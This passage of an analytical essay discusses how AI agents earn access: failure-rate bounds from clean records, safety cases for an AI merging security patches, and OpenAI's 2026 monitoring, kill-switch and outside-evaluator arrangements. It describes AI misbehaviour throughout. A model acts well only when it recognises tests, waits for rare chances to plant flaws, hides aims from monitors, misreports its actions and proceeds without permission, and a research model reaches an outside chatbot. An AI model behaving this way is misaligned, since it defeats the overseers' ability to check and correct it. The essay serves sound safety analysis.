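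The company also has to be able to withdraw access quickly. In September 2026, OpenAI's monitoring detected a research model reaching an outside chatbot, and a person acknowledged the alert. But the run continued until staff shut it down by hand about 2.5 hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. OpenAI then built Control Room, which can cut off a research job within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. If Control Room fails, it blocks all jobs, as Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs*.

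Blocking everything is a sensible default for research, but it is harder for a company whose AI sorts security alerts, because the alerts keep coming when the AI stops. The company needs enough trained staff to take over, or it will hesitate to switch off an AI it no longer trusts.

### What a clean record proves

As with seeded flaws, the chance that an AI completes n independent tasks without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is its true failure rate. The highest failure rate that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time is called the 95% upper bound:

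(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If an AI completes 3,000 tasks without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 0.1%. At a million tasks a year, a rate within that bound could mean up to 1,000 failures. The true rate could be much lower, but the record alone isn't enough to establish that.

A large number of tasks also helps less than it seems to. If an AI works for a year without a failure and then does the same amount of similar work, the upper bound on expected failures in the second year is about three (3/n × n), whether it does 200 tasks a year or 200,000. Three failures may be tolerable if they are wrongly closed alerts, but not if they are backdoors in a library like XZ Utils.

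In the earlier example, an AI that fixes and releases a library alone must do harm no more than once in about 280,000 jobs. Showing this by track record would take 840,000 clean jobs, or 840 years at 1,000 jobs a year. If a person approves each release, the limit is one in 14,000, which would still take 42 years to show. Either arrangement therefore needs evidence beyond a track record.

One failure in 3,000 tasks raises the bound to only about 0.16%. Undetected failures can matter more. If people notice a share d of failures, the bound becomes:

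p ≈ 3/(n × d)

If people notice only one missed flaw in ten, 3,000 apparently clean scans allow a failure rate of 1%, not 0.1%.

### When a good record misleads

The calculation assumes that future tasks resemble past ones and that the AI behaves the same way on both. The second assumption can fail if the AI recognises tests. An AI reviewing old alerts, for example, could often tell from their dates that somebody already knows the answers.

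Suppose a model recognises 90% of 3,000 tests as tests and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 300 runs are then evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test, so the upper bound on its rate of misbehaviour in that case rises to 1%. If the model misbehaves only when it sees very strong signs that a task is real, even those 300 runs prove little.

OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines advise developers to track whether models recognise tests, and to set thresholds that block progress, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Developers can count how often a model's written reasoning mentions a test, but that count is a minimum because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. The guidelines also say that automated graders shouldn't see the model's reasoning during training. If graders penalised a model for writing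 "this looks like a test", it might learn to stop writing that but still act on the suspicion. A developer that publishes a clean test record should also publish the recognition rate, because the record is hard to interpret without it.

A new model version can also make an old track record obsolete. According to thezvi, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about which actions it had taken, and more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking for permission. A company that had spent September building trust in GPT-6 Astra could not safely have transferred that trust to its successor. It makes sense to start a new track record for each version and keep the old version in the sensitive job until the new one has earned its own. Changes to the AI's tools or standing instructions also call for new tests, since they can change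 its behaviour a lot.

Harder tasks cause a similar problem. If 2,970 of the 3,000 clean tasks were easy and 30 were hard, the bound for hard tasks would be about 10%. Companies should therefore keep separate records for different kinds of work and give access only for the kinds with enough evidence.

The worst case is a model that misbehaves only when a rare opportunity arises. Suppose it would always exploit a certain kind of opening, but only one task in 10,000 offers one. A run of 3,000 tasks would have a 74% chance of including no such opening, so the model would probably finish with a perfect record. Testers would need about 30,000 ordinary tasks for a 95% chance of including at least one. Staging the opening is much quicker, but the model may recognise that it is being tested.

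Finally, the tasks have to be independent, which they aren't if copies of the AI can influence one another, as they did in the July 2026 attack.

### A safety case for merging patches

No single record is enough, so a developer needs an argument that combines several kinds of evidence. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries where failures can kill people have long used such arguments. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI developers, too, should be able to explain why they think their systems don't pose unacceptable risk.

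The maintainers of a widely used library might consider letting an AI merge small security patches. The AI would not be allowed to change test files, build scripts or release settings. A different model would attack each patch, and merged patches would wait two weeks before a maintainer approved a release. The main claim would be that this version of the AI, under these conditions, won't add an unacceptable risk for the library's users. That claim would depend on five smaller ones.

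| Claim | Evidence | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|
| The AI can merge only permitted changes | Tests of the software that enforces the limits | A permitted change can still weaken security |
| Its honest mistakes are rare | Later review of its past patches, counted separately by difficulty | Few of the past patches were hard |
| It doesn't plant flaws | Staged opportunities, training records and study of the model's internals | It may recognise the tests or wait for a rare chance |
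| Outsiders can't hijack it | Tests with hostile bug reports and code comments | Attackers may use a method nobody tested |
| People would catch a bad merge before release | Bad patches that testers slip into the queue | Maintainers may stop reading carefully |

The claim that the AI doesn't plant flaws has the weakest support. If it is false, the project depends on the last claim, that people would catch a bad merge. Suppose testers slip in 60 bad patches and the maintainers catch them all. The upper bound on the maintainers' miss rate is still about 5%, and an attacker would choose the kind of patch they are most likely to miss.

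A safety case must also list the conditions that would invalidate it. Here, those should include a new model version, a change to the AI's permissions, and a month in which the maintainers approved releases without reading the patches. If any of these occurs, the maintainers can withdraw permission without first proving that the AI did something wrong.

A general weakness of the method is that a list of claims covers only the failures somebody thought of. thezvi worries about how OpenAI's guidelines enumerate risks in this way. The guidelines include dissents and "pre-mortems", in which people imagine that a plan has failed and explain why, which are meant to reduce this weakness. A library could do the same by asking a maintainer who opposes automatic merging to write the strongest case against it.

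### How OpenAI trades evidence against restrictions

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges as models become more capable.

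The Indian Express notes that the guidelines cover only this kind of training, not a model's later use inside or outside the company. So a model could pass every check in them without anyone having shown that it can safely merge patches. By November, Raj reports, OpenAI had a wider rule that still covered only research. It required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model works as an agent.

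OpenAI's November document on managing risk describes three stages for a model: research, use by staff, and release to customers. The model needs a safety review before each new stage. During training, when the model's alignment is least certain, OpenAI relies more on sandboxes and monitoring and gives it no live internet access. Once staff use the model, it may have access to the internet, their workplace messages, code repositories and internal infrastructure. OpenAI then relies more on alignment, along with monitoring and limits built into the surrounding system.

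Under the formula from the first section, if an AI could do 100 times as much damage outside the sandbox, it would have to do harm one-hundredth as often to keep the expected harm the same. Showing that with a clean record would take 300,000 tasks instead of 3,000. The evidence needed therefore grows in proportion to the possible damage.

In August 2026, OpenAI held back its largest planned training run while it gathered "more evidence of alignment" from smaller runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). This is cautious, but smaller runs may not produce the behaviour that a larger run would.

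Restrictions are also easier to test than alignment. A company can attack its own sandbox today and fix the weaknesses it finds. To judge alignment, it has to predict how the model will behave in situations the model hasn't faced, including some that nobody can safely stage. It seems reasonable to remove a restriction when others would still contain most of the damage. Removing the last one because the model has behaved well behind it seems much riskier.

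How well people can monitor a model also depends partly on the model itself. OpenAI calls a model more "monitorable" if it writes in its reasoning that it intends to cheat. It has found that monitoring becomes harder as models become more capable. In December 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed requiring companies to prove they have adequate safeguards before a model passes each set level of capability. For the first such level, OpenAI wants the criteria to focus on whether people can still monitor the model. A more capable version with an equally good record might therefore deserve less access than its predecessor if people can no longer follow what it is doing.

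### Evidence about hidden aims

Training records can show whether a developer rewarded bad behaviour. They are most useful when they reveal a problem, such as OpenAI rewarding agents for getting around a restriction in some tasks. They can't establish what a model learned, because a model might pick up an unintended aim from rewards that looked harmless.

Apollo Research, one of four outside groups that OpenAI chose in November 2026 to assess its models, will examine training records as part of a broader argument. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a team of six will spend four months testing four claims: that training didn't encourage models to work against their developers, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't tried it during internal use, and that people could detect the reasoning behind it. The last claim matters most because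 a lack of known attempts would mean much less if a model could plot without leaving a trace in its reasoning.

Another approach is to study the model's internals, the calculations it performs while producing text, which could reveal deception that doesn't show in the text. OpenAI already does this in monitoring. Help Net Security reports that small programs called classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. Goodfire, another of the four groups, will study internals during training. But a classifier finds patterns like the ones people built it to find, and a hidden aim may look different. An alarm is therefore a good reason to investigate, but the lack of one is only modest evidence that the model is safe.

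Independent evaluators can look for problems that a developer would prefer not to find, and they have less to gain from a favourable result. METR will examine misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that existing monitors may have missed. Transluce will check the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the assessors can see unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems. That is much more access than an ordinary customer has, but a model that hides its aims from its developer may also hide them from outside evaluators.

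Critics say evaluators' access is still too narrow. Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out that no evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two groups seem able to talk to employees, according to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She thinks talking to staff helps evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the assessments over time.

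Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can choose which staff Apollo speaks to and withhold information for reasons such as security. It also notes that the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack spent only six days at OpenAI. But thezvi reports that OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and that Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.

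These limits weaken some conclusions more than others. An evaluator who sees only some documents can still show that a particular test was badly designed. Showing that a model has no hidden aim requires a much wider search, so every restriction on what the evaluator can see makes that conclusion less convincing. thezvi adds that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which much of its safety case depends on.

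Incident reports are useful because they describe real behaviour, often in situations no tester designed. According to ITPro, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, claims in a lawsuit that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" at OpenAI. But the number of incidents is hard to interpret, because a company that monitors its models closely will report more of them than one that hardly looks, and anything a model successfully hides won't appear at all. Reports are more useful if they include the number of tasks monitored and the attempts that failed. OpenAI's guidelines also recommend keeping records of agents' work in storage that nobody can alter, so investigators could search them again as their methods improve.

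### Is any of it enough?

OpenAI says its stronger requirements make it more confident that it can move forward safely. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi reports that David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, resigned because he thinks AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough". Robinson argues that people need to look at the companies' culture as well as specific rules and laws. A safety case depends on staff who report bad results and managers who act on them, so a company with a poor culture could produce a well-organised safety case from incomplete evidence.

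thezvi thinks that following all of OpenAI's September guidelines would be a large improvement, but wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced intelligence. Altman and Brockman go further in one respect, arguing that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand, according to OpenAI. Evidence of alignment alone would then not justify unlimited access.

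The disagreement matters less for an AI that closes one narrow type of false alarm, because people can keep sampling its decisions and the company can design its other defences to limit the damage from a mistake. It matters much more for the AI that merges patches, because training records, internal audits and outside tests could all look good even if the model would plant a single well-placed flaw. Until better evidence exists, the maintainers could let the AI merge routine fixes but should keep the two-week wait and make every release decision themselves.
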